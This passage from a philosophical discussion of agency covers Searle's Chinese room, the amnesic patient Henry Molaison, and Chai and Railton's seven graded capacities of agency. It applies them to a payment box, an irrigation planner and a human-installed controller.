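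It is less clear whether the experiment removed *understanding*. A programmer could presumably fix the valve example by adding the line "EFFECT_1 excludes EFFECT_2". The person in Searle's room could follow that line as one more instruction about shapes, without learning what a valve is. The experimenters had hidden information the agent needed about which effects are incompatible.

The case of Henry Molaison, an American patient, also raises a problem for the claim about persistence. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of new events, though he kept many earlier ones. His condition was roughly that of the system McFadzean reset to the same starting commitments before every episode. Yet Molaison went on doing crosswords, holding conversations and cooperating with researchers for decades, and it would be strange to say that he had stopped being an agent. Either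 the claim overstates how much persistence matters to agency, or it concerns a more demanding kind of agency than the ordinary one.

### Agency by degrees

Chai and Railton avoid drawing a single threshold. They list seven capacities in an agent's architecture, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. representing the surroundings, its own state and the behaviour available to it
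2. having goals or values and directing resources towards them
3. assigning expected values to possible behaviours
4. selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or other criteria
5. planning sequences of actions and monitoring its own progress
6. learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
7. doing all this more or less independently of outside control

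A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a room's layout and starts itself when the floor is dusty has a modest share of these capacities. So does a sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for somewhere on the reef to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as people remember how limited it is. At the bottom of the range are nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches, which only start one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus.

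The payment box ranks near the light switch. It represents a payee and an amount, and it selects between signing and refusing, but it has no expectations, makes no plans and learns nothing. The irrigation planner ranks higher on almost everything because it forecasts, compares schedules and corrects itself when the soil stays dry. The grower chose the planner's goal, but that doesn't disqualify it. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems, and they count such systems as agents anyway. Barandiaran and colleagues would not, because the two groups disagree about whether a goal must originate in the agent or only guide it.

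Actuation authority is not one of the seven capacities. The closest is independence from outside control, and a system needs the other six before it can do much independently. If the grower installs a controller that can refuse the planner's requests, she reduces the planner's independence but not its other capacities. By this measure, the planner becomes slightly less of an agent, and the controller is still close to a light switch even though it has authority over the valves.
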